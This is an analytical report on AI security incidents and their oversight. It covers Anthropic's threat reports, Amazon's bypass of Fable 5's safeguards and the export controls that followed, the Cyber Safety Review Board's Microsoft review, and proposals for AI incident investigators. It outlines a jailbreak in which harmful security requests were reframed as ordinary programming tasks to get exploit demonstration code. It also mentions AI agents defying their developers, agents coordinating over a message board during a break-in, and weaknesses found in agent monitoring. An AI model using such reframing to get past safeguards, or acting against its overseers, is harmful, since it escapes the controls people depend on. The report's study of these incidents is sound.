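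### How other threat reports compare

Five weeks before Anthropic's report, the security firm Volexity described another hacking group that used AI and had suspected links to China. According to The Stack, Volexity published indicators and details of the group's methods. It couldn't see the attackers' conversations with a chatbot, so it inferred their use of AI from the pace and variety of the attacks and from "nonsensical decisions" that a person would be unlikely to make. It acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove this. Volexity had good evidence of the attack but indirect evidence of the AI use, while Anthropic had the reverse. A joint report by a provider and a firm that works for the victims would be much stronger than either report.

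OpenAI's threat report of October 2025 mapped attackers' behaviour to the MITRE ATT&CK framework, which Anthropic's report did not do. OpenAI judged the quality of what attackers had made with its models rather than estimating the AI's share of the work. It described some of their programs as "basic" and typical of malware of "low-to-mid maturity". Other experts can dispute such a judgement if they see the code, and it doesn't make OpenAI's product look good.

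Google's best-known disclosure of Chinese hacking was about a break-in at Google itself. Hansen told Congress that Chinese hackers had compromised the company in 2009, in a campaign against 25 companies, and that Google "spoke openly about it". As a victim, Google had its own records of the intrusion, whereas Anthropic would have had to get such records from somebody else.

Anthropic's report of September 2026 is much better than its first. The clearest comparison is with its case study of a Russian espionage group.

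| | Campaign reported in November 2025 | Russian group reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | None | A section of indicators |
| Attackers' tools | Types only | Malware named for Windows, Android and iOS |
| Targets | About 30, by industry | More than 20, by type and region, with several break-ins described |
| Attribution | Chinese state, "high confidence" | "Consistent with public reporting" on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group |
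| AI's contribution | 80 to 90% of tactical work | No percentage; a description of each stage |
| Outside evidence | None cited | A Microsoft report from July 2026 on the same method of attack |

The Microsoft report is valuable because it predates Anthropic's and describes how the group attacked guests through hotel wifi. It supports Anthropic's account of the attack, but not of Claude's part in it. The new indicators also show that an AI provider can publish such material, so their absence in 2025 seems more likely to have been a choice.

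Anthropic still hasn't found a good way to measure how much AI helps attackers. It now uses the term "uplift" for the extra harm attackers do with AI compared with without it, and it looks at speed, scale and depth. It reports that one criminal group took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. But it doesn't say how long the same theft would have taken without AI. Where a security firm had already studied a group, Anthropic could compare the group's attacks before and after it began using Claude. Without such a baseline, Anthropic's conclusions can go beyond its evidence. For example, it wrote that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders", then added two sentences later that attackers can now outpace them "at least in theory".

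In the September report, Anthropic also wrote that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its newest models, Fable and Mythos, and credited their safeguards. This may be true, but attackers who fooled the safeguards might also have escaped notice, and Anthropic didn't publish an estimate of how much misuse it misses.

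## Amazon's report on a flaw in Anthropic's Fable 5

In June 2026 Amazon's researchers reported getting past the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, and three days after the model's release the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw it. Anthropic confirmed the flaw and later repaired it. The flaw was probably minor, but Amazon does not appear to have published its report, so the public knows its contents mostly from Anthropic and a reviewer Anthropic chose.

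### Four days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use Anthropic's best hacking models to find flaws in their own software. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Any jailbreak of Fable 5 was bound to alarm officials because Anthropic had called the underlying model too dangerous to sell openly.

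*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Amazon's researchers promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

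A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes' notice at 1 p.m. on 12 June to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national could use the models, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

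The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. Both accounts can be true. Anthropic later had to train a new classifier to block the technique, which it could hardly have done in 90 minutes, so in practice its only choices were to withdraw the models or refuse.

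Amazon's report was probably not the only cause of the controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic after it offered Mythos to about 50 more organisations than they had approved, including a South Korean telecoms company the officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic and the Pentagon were already fighting each other in court. The government's harsh reaction is therefore poor evidence of how serious the flaw was.

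### Amazon's interests

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares. Amazon therefore had a strong financial reason to keep a flaw in Anthropic's model quiet.

Amazon also hosts Anthropic's models. It sells access to them through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, and Anthropic trains and runs models on Amazon's chips, as The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* points out. Losing Fable 5 cost Amazon sales. As a Glasswing partner, Amazon may also have lost a tool its security staff used. But it has to defend its own and its customers' computers, and would suffer if criminals used Fable 5 to attack them.

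Amazon also sells models that compete with Anthropic's. *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a post by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advertises Bedrock's "broadest selection of models available anywhere". Amazon develops its own models and an AI agent that finds and repairs security flaws. Some customers who lost access to Fable 5 might have bought one of these instead, though others might have gone to a different cloud company. In the same post, AWS said it was "excited" to offer Fable 5 again.

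Gizmodo's *Why Would Amazon’s CEO Try to Kneecap Anthropic by Tattling to Trump?* suggests that Jassy had a grudge against Anthropic and may have been firing "a warning shot". Less than a month after taking Amazon's latest investment, Anthropic had reportedly committed to spending $200 billion on Google's cloud services. The timing is the only evidence for this motive. Jassy almost certainly knew that the administration disliked Anthropic, as Herrera and Nolan note, but nobody has shown that he expected export controls.

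Amazon's interests conflict so much that a critic could have called almost anything it did selfish. If it had said nothing, critics could easily have accused it of protecting its investment. Because self-interest could explain both the warning and silence, it gives readers almost no reason to believe or doubt the warning.

Amazon's only public explanation was that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it doesn't share the details. This implies but doesn't state that the government had asked for Amazon's opinion. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked. The unnamed sources also have interests of their own. The account of the unrelated phone call comes from two people familiar with Amazon, and it makes the company look less like an informer than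 Axios' version does, in which Amazon called officials to share the report. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) reports that Reuters also had its own source for Jassy's involvement.

| Claim | Basis | How far to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic confirmed it | Established |
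| Jassy raised the matter with officials | Unnamed sources, speaking to several news organisations | Very likely |
| Amazon told Anthropic before it told the government | Herrera and Nolan | Plausible, but nobody has published a date |
| The government asked Amazon for feedback on the model | One unnamed source, via Nolan | Unclear |
| A group linked to China had already used the jailbreak | Unnamed sources quoted by Semafor, via Nolan | No public evidence |
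| Amazon was punishing Anthropic for its deal with Google | Gizmodo's guess | No evidence beyond the timing |

When a company reports a flaw in another company's model, readers can usually set aside its motive when judging whether the flaw exists, because the developer can repeat the test and has a strong incentive to say so if the result doesn't hold up. Anthropic reproduced Amazon's finding. Motive matters more in judging what the reporting company chose to test, whom it told and how alarming it made the result sound. Amazon seems to have told Anthropic first, which is normal practice, but Anthropic had at most two days before Jassy spoke to officials.

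### What the report contained

Katie Moussouris, the reviewer Anthropic chose, described Amazon's research in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems, but it helped when the researchers presented the task as ordinary programming. They then turned its output, partly by hand, into short programs.

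People describe those programs differently. Moussouris wrote that they test whether a repair works. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, said the White House seemed alarmed that Fable 5 could write a "proof of concept", which demonstrates a flaw and can serve as a blueprint for an attack. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that in one case the model had produced code showing how a flaw "could be exploited". All three descriptions may fit the same program, since one way to test a repair is to repeat the attack and see whether it fails.

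Anthropic had left this code out of its statement of 12 June, which described the finding as "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It wrote the statement within hours of the directive, but it had already reviewed the report and must have seen the part that apparently worried officials most. "Previously known" also fits badly with the planted flaws, which a model has to find for itself, whereas it may have read about public flaws during its training.

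Anthropic also changed its position on whether its safeguards had failed. On 12 June, according to Axios, it told officials that the jailbreak didn't reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By 30 June it was calling the finding a bypass and a "borderline case". In a list published in July, Anthropic classified finding flaws that other models can already find as a low-risk use, and it blocks many low-risk uses only as a precaution. It classified developing exploits as a high-risk use, which Fable 5 is supposed to block. By these rules the flaw-finding was low-risk, but the demonstration code may have been high-risk, and outsiders can't tell without seeing it.

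In June Amazon had a good reason not to publish the report, because the technique still worked. Anthropic now blocks the technique, so that reason has mostly gone, and Amazon could publish at least the code samples and the results for each model.

### Moussouris's review

Anthropic gave Moussouris the report privately and asked for her opinion. She founded Luta Security, which helps organisations deal with reports of flaws in their software, and she co-wrote the international standards for handling such reports. Anthropic has not explained why it picked her, but she was plainly qualified. Her post suggests that she received the report before anyone expected export controls.

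She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (*The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*). She didn't mention payment in her own post, but she disclosed that Anthropic had supplied the report, that she had signed an open letter against the controls, and that she sat on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the agency that had issued the controls.

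Her past work probably influenced her more than money could have. She had spent years renegotiating international export controls on hacking software, which she thought hurt defenders, so Anthropic could have guessed what she would say about the controls in this case. A company that chooses a reviewer with well-known views doesn't need to pay or pressure them. After the models returned, she also criticised Anthropic, complaining in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that its new safeguards got in the way of routine defensive work. This suggests she wasn't simply taking Anthropic's side, although the criticism follows from the same beliefs.

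Moussouris told Axios that officials had reacted in a way that seemed "way out of line" with what Amazon's researchers had found. She was well placed to judge that, but not whether officials had other grounds. A White House spokesperson told The Atlantic that the jailbreak was "very serious" and that the details were classified. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions a second researcher who claimed to have jailbroken the model. In her post, Moussouris describes reading Amazon's report but not repeating its tests.

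She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. But Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that it showed Fable 5 finding flaws in at least four programs, which he considered "a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information". He may have read the report or only heard it described, but his view of the severity supports hers.

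She was only half right in predicting that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and admits that it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It didn't publish the number of attempts behind the 99% figure. If one attempt in a hundred got through, somebody who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

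Officials did not publicly answer Moussouris's account of the report. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that the administration instead cast her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics do not change what Amazon's researchers typed or what the model wrote back. It was reasonable to distrust a reviewer chosen by Anthropic, but officials could have given the report to another one.

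### How to test whether the flaw was serious

Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that Amazon's findings did not appear to be unique to Anthropic's models. He told The Atlantic that this kind of flaw-finding was "already well within the capabilities of other models". He now works for Corridor, an AI coding security company, and may have a commercial interest in keeping strong models available.

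He also organised security leaders' open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, which Moussouris signed. The signatories, who eventually numbered nearly 150, argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same work. But Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report and opposed the controls "whatever the paper says". The signatures therefore show how unpopular the controls were among security experts, but are weak evidence about this particular flaw.

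A fair test would give the same requests and Amazon's code samples to Fable 5, with and without the bypass, and to other publicly available models, repeating each request many times. Graders who didn't know which model wrote each answer would count the real flaws, false alarms and working demonstrations. They would also record how much human help each model needed, since Amazon's researchers did some of the work by hand. Amazon, Anthropic and the administration should not choose the tester, because each has already taken a position.

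The test would need a lot of code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable 5 found 18 of 20 planted flaws and another model found 15. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about 40% of the time. If they found 180 and 150 of 200, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

Anthropic ran part of this comparison itself. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5, and that all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration code. Five of the eight were Anthropic's own models, and it didn't give the number of attempts, the success rates or how much help each model received. The result is still fairly believable because Anthropic had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and either could have contradicted its claims.

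The task in Anthropic's test was too easy. If even Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, could write the demonstration, the task can't show what Fable 5 might do that other models can't. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed Mythos. On that view, Amazon's simple examples mattered because they showed that the safeguards around a much stronger model could be bypassed. To test this, someone would have to check whether the bypass gets Fable 5 to find flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other public models miss. Stamos doubted that it would, and said that Amazon had not claimed that it did.

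No government body appears to have published either test, though officials may have compared models in secret. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported this fairly, the department imposed the controls even though its own experts thought well of the safeguards. But the wording is Anthropic's, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

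*Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, published on 26 June 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, described the flaw's severity as still contested. It recommended that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a standing process to reproduce reported jailbreaks and try them on models from across the industry, which would be close to the test needed in this case.

Outsiders have since used a single method to compare companies' safeguards, though they didn't test Amazon's finding. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as techniques that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. The August study found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards are strong by the industry's standards, but it doesn't rule out serious gaps, because the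 result depends on who is searching. The same method found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had found one within six hours in April. OpenAI may have fixed it between the two tests.

### The criteria proposed when Fable 5 returned

The government doesn't appear to have published any standard that Fable 5 had to meet before it could return. Anthropic blocked the reported technique and made several voluntary promises, including earlier access to new models for government testers and advance copies of its threat intelligence reports. It also proposed four criteria for judging jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

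In July Anthropic turned these into a draft scale from CJS-0, for findings of no real concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that gives the attacker nothing beyond existing tools is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria.

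Based on Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's finding would presumably score CJS-0. The draft therefore incorporates the argument Anthropic had been making since 12 June, which is a reason to check the draft carefully. The criterion still seems right. CNAS, which had no model to defend, also proposed asking whether the abilities a jailbreak unlocks are already available.

The choice of comparison models could decide the score. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it. By the same logic, a competitor that releases a capable model with weak safeguards lowers the scores of jailbreaks of other developers' models. A developer scoring a jailbreak of its own model would have an incentive to choose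 the most capable comparison model it could find.

Anthropic's draft limits this a little, because reviewers may raise a calculated score but not lower it, but it doesn't require anyone independent to do the calculation. CNAS would give the job to government agencies, but in June the government was in a dispute with the company whose model it was judging. Senator Mark Warner, who favours more AI regulation, told CyberScoop that such decisions need "clear rules and consistent standards". If officials had written the rules before they knew whose model they would apply to, it would have been harder for either side to interpret them in its own favour.

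## The US board that corrected Microsoft's account of a breach

METR and Redwood Research could investigate OpenAI only because OpenAI invited them. Two years earlier, the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board had questioned Microsoft about a breach without being invited. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) revealed that Microsoft had published a cause for the breach without evidence and left it uncorrected for six months. The breach involved a cloud email service, not an AI model, but the board is a good precedent for a standing investigator of AI incidents. It is also a warning, because a new administration removed its members less than a year after the report came out.

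### The stolen key and the customer who noticed

In May 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government began reading email on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The hackers had a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems used to produce passes showing that a user had logged in. With the key, they could make their own passes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in March 2021. A separate flaw let passes signed with it open business and government mailboxes too.

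The State Department discovered the breach. On 15 June its security staff noticed unusual access to its email, and the next day an alarm they had built, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alarm had gone off falsely before, but they investigated and called Microsoft. Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had used stolen passwords or compromised devices. It did not realise until 26 June that they were forging authentication tokens with Microsoft's own key.

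The alarm relied on a detailed log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Few other victims, if any, had bought one. When the Commerce Department learned it was also a victim, Microsoft could turn the log on from then on but couldn't supply earlier records. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying Microsoft's claims about earlier activity for the same reason. Microsoft first told Commerce that the hackers had got in on 21 June, but logs it provided later put the date at 6 June.

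A host can therefore control its customers' evidence as well as its own. In 2026 Hugging Face and OpenAI could correct each other because each had its own logs, but most of Microsoft's customers had little to check Microsoft's account against. The board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs for free and keep them for at least six months.

### A cause without evidence

Microsoft explained the theft on 6 September 2023 in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*. According to this account, a system that signed passes crashed in April 2021, and a software fault left the key in the crash dump, a snapshot that engineers use to find the cause of a crash. Staff then moved the dump to a less protected network, where the hackers later took over the account of an engineer who had access to it.

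Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft and called its account of how the key was stolen "the most probable mechanism". But it presented the earlier steps as findings of its investigation, including that the fault "allowed the key to be present in the crash dump". Nobody had found a dump with the key in it, though most readers would have assumed that somebody had. The board says Microsoft had only theorised that such a leak was technically possible.

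The trade press repeated the story. TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* described the key as "accidentally lurking" in the engineers' network, and TechTarget later added a note about the correction.

| | What Microsoft told the public | What Microsoft told the board |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2023 | The key leaked through a crash dump, and the investigation "has concluded" | Nothing yet on this point |
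| November 2023 | No change | It had found no dump containing the key, and had realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate |
| In a later written reply | No change | Explaining how it was considering an update would reveal privileged legal advice |
| 5 March 2024 | No change | It would publish an update "in the near future" |
| 12 March 2024 | It had not found a dump containing the key | |

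Microsoft took 188 days to correct its explanation, and the board wrote that it did so "only after the Board's repeated questioning". The board is the only public source for those exchanges and had an interest in taking credit, but the dates support its account. Microsoft published the correction a week after promising one and eight days before the date on the board's report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures* says the report came out on 2 April. In the correction, Microsoft cited its "continued commitment to transparency and trust" and didn't mention the board.

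The September post may have been an honest overstatement. Microsoft's silence afterwards is harder to excuse because outsiders have evidence of what it knew and when, which is rare. Microsoft told the board that the errors were "not material", so it may have sincerely thought that customers didn't need a correction.

The board disagreed, and it had the better argument. A customer who believes Microsoft has found and fixed the cause will take fewer precautions than one who knows Microsoft doesn't know how the thieves got in. Microsoft had also told customers that it had fixed the fault that put the key in the dump. It conceded in the correction that this fault didn't affect whether the key could be there.

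Microsoft dated the correction and placed it above the original text, which was good practice. But the correction began with what hadn't changed, and Microsoft kept its "leading hypothesis" that the key had leaked through operational errors and a compromised engineer's account. The board found no evidence for that either. Neither Microsoft nor the board ever established how or when the hackers got the key.

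The security company Wiz had already caught an earlier understatement in July 2023, when it concluded that the key could sign passes for many more kinds of application than Microsoft had reported. But as an outsider, Wiz couldn't have known whether Microsoft had found a dump containing the key. Finding that out required asking Microsoft repeatedly.

### What the board could and could not do

The Biden administration set up the board in 2022 under an executive order, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Trump administration disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* (2025). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) describes it as a public-private partnership that reviewed major incidents and made recommendations. Of the twelve members who took part in the Microsoft review, eight were federal officials and four came from the bank Truist, the telecoms company Verizon and two non-profits.

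The board couldn't fine anyone or order a repair, and because it had no subpoena power, it depended on what companies chose to tell it. Its chair and deputy chair thanked Microsoft for "full cooperation", which overstated the company's help, given its reply about privileged advice. Microsoft probably cooperated in part because the US government was both a major customer and a victim. A company with less to lose could have refused. To partly make up for the lack of legal power, the board recommended that the cybersecurity agency CISA check each year which protections the big cloud companies had adopted and publicly name any that wouldn't answer.

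Subpoenas couldn't have produced the logs that might have shown how the hackers got the key, because Microsoft hadn't kept them.

The board had conflicts of interest too. Its outside members kept their jobs in industry and served as special government employees. Federal law bars such employees from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. The board's report lists the members who took part but not any who recused themselves, so readers can't judge how well this rule worked.

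The officials on the board had less obvious conflicts. CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency each had a member on it, although all three had helped respond to the breach and also gave evidence. The board also interviewed Amazon, Google and Oracle, which compete with Microsoft, and used what it learned about other cloud companies to conclude that they had protections Microsoft lacked. The conclusion may well be right, but it would be stronger if someone had tested the competitors' systems.

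The board's report also has flaws. It says Microsoft cancelled the stolen key on 24 June, two days before discovering that the hackers were using it. Many of its footnotes contain only the word "Anonymized", so outsiders can't trace the claims they support.

Still, the board decided what to ask and what to publish. It printed Microsoft's evasive reply about legal advice and called the company's security culture inadequate.

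### The end of the board

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the acting homeland security secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that the memo gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources". The board had been investigating how hackers backed by China got into nine US telecoms firms, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Computing's *Trump disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that Daniel Cuthbert, who co-chaired a British government panel on cybersecurity, said the board's report on the hacks would have been vitally important to many countries. A letter published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025) urged the new secretary to reinstate the members or quickly appoint qualified replacements.

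The memo removed the board's members but did not abolish the board, which can't investigate anything without them. The department later listed its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board for termination as well, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

Nothing equivalent appears to have replaced the Cyber Safety Review Board. After the Hugging Face break-in, Public Citizen asked Congress for an inquiry in *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a similar request to the administration from a coalition of AI policy groups. In September, Mills reported that Senator Josh Hawley was opening an inquiry through a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. Hawley wanted internal messages and technical records by 1 October, and complained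 that the outside reviewers had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI responded that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

A Senate inquiry can obtain documents that no invited reviewer would see. But it depends on a senator taking an interest, and senators don't usually employ people who can read thousands of agent transcripts.

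### Proposals for an AI investigator

METR published its proposal on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log cases in which agents defy their developers or users, and to investigate the worst cases in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. METR had documented 44 such incidents in a report that May.

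METR wants investigators to find out what caused the misbehaviour, whether particular training runs had rewarded it, and whether the company's planned repairs would fix the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. Ideally, they would also retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour stopped. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower first reports to establish the basic facts sooner.

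METR's proposal goes further than the Cyber Safety Review Board's review of Microsoft because it includes experiments as well as interviews, but it depends on companies agreeing to it. METR also has an interest in the proposal because it is an obvious candidate to do the work. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments, partly to investigate AI incidents. This interest is no reason to reject the proposal, but someone other than METR should choose who investigates.

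In September, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of LawAI proposed a federal investigative agency with legal powers, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents (Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*). They argue that no agency now has both the authority and the expertise to examine an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Their earlier paper, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), called for stronger information-sharing rules.

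| | Cyber Safety Review Board | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB | Arnold and Llerena's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts an inquiry | A decision by the government | The company's invitation | An accident | Triggers set in law |
| Access to evidence | Voluntary | What the company agrees to supply | Subpoenas; airlines must preserve wreckage and records | Power to compel documents and testimony |
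| Funding | Federal government | METR's own funds, plus free OpenAI credits | Congress | Congress |
| Control of the text | The board | The reviewers, subject to OpenAI's redactions | The NTSB | Not spelled out |

The NTSB is independent enough to criticise other parts of the government. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026) describes its dispute with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, over a mid-air collision that killed 67 people near Washington in January 2025. The NTSB publicly rated the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations "unacceptable". In one of those responses, the FAA had not agreed to require a warning system that, according to the NTSB's chair, could have alerted the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the crash. The NTSB can investigate accidents and publicly embarrass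 those who ignore its recommendations, but it can't force them to act.

Arnold and Llerena would allow investigations only after clear triggers and limit them to the incident in question. This protects companies from open-ended searches but could exclude the most useful evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that reporting systems in aviation and other dangerous industries also collect reports of near-misses. OpenAI staff understood the alert of 27 June but did not act on it. The event harmed no outsider and might not have triggered an inquiry. An investigator that opened a case in July would need permission to examine what happened in June.

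Six members of the House proposed a different approach in a July bill. It would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to security audits by firms the Commerce Department accredits, according to an article posted by Representative Lieu's office. Audits might prevent some incidents, but they wouldn't make anyone responsible for explaining those that still happen.

### Objections to a standing investigator

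Companies can reasonably worry about trade secrets. An investigator with model transcripts and training data would be an attractive target for spies, and the Microsoft breach showed that even US government departments can have their email stolen. METR, an outside research group, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. It would probably be safest for investigators to work on the company's own computers, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, and for the law to protect what they learn. Microsoft's briefings to the board suggest that an inquiry can cover sensitive systems and still produce a useful public report.

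Microsoft made its urgent repairs between 24 June and 3 July 2023, before the government announced the review on 11 August. The inquiry therefore didn't distract engineers from those repairs, though an inquiry might do so in other cases. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), the National Security Agency's member of the board, credited Microsoft with significant effort on its underlying security.

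The conflict is sharper when a repair destroys evidence. OpenAI erased the agents' message board by rebuilding a server in early July 2026. A duty to preserve records would have required it to copy the server first. Stopping the agents should come before copying if they are still active, but once they are cut off, copying seems a modest burden. The board took seven months to review Microsoft, and an AI company may replace the models involved in that time, so METR's idea of early, narrower reports is a good one.

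The hardest objection to answer is that companies will volunteer less information if an investigator might use it against them. Platformer noted that OpenAI didn't have to publish as much detail as it did about the break-in. Microsoft's admission to the board in November 2023 was also voluntary, and under a subpoena the company might have responded through its lawyers instead.

Voluntary candour didn't serve Microsoft's customers very well, because they waited until March for a correction that the board had heard in November. The law can also make it less risky for companies to speak frankly. NTSB accident reports, for example, can't be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though the underlying facts can still come out. A similar rule for AI incidents would weaken one of the main reasons companies have for not writing down their findings, though it wouldn't remove the fear of bad publicity.

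Finally, few people can do this work, and AI companies employ many of them. The Cyber Safety Review Board's twelve members had other jobs, but they completed their review by questioning 20 organisations. Small teams can also achieve a lot with good access. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks examining OpenAI's monitoring of its agents and found several new weaknesses.

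Arnold and Llerena suggest that a federal investigator could hire groups such as METR. These groups would still want good relations with AI companies for their other work, so the conflict METR disclosed in its OpenAI investigation would remain. But the agency would choose them, pay them and control the published text, so the company would have much less influence over the result. Congress would need to create the agency by statute, because an acting secretary was able to remove all the members of the last board with a memo.

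## What the law requires providers to report

No standing body investigates AI incidents, so officials depend mostly on what the law requires companies to report. In July 2026 the law required very little. California officials decided that their state's law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, New York's law had not taken effect, and the European rules may not have covered the model that did most of the damage. State prosecutors and members of Congress have since demanded OpenAI's internal records, but nothing they obtained appears to have become public.

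### Three sets of rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that only hosts other people's models has no duties under it. New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice adds the details.

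| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What they report | "Critical safety incidents" | The same | "Serious incidents" |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
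| Who sees the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

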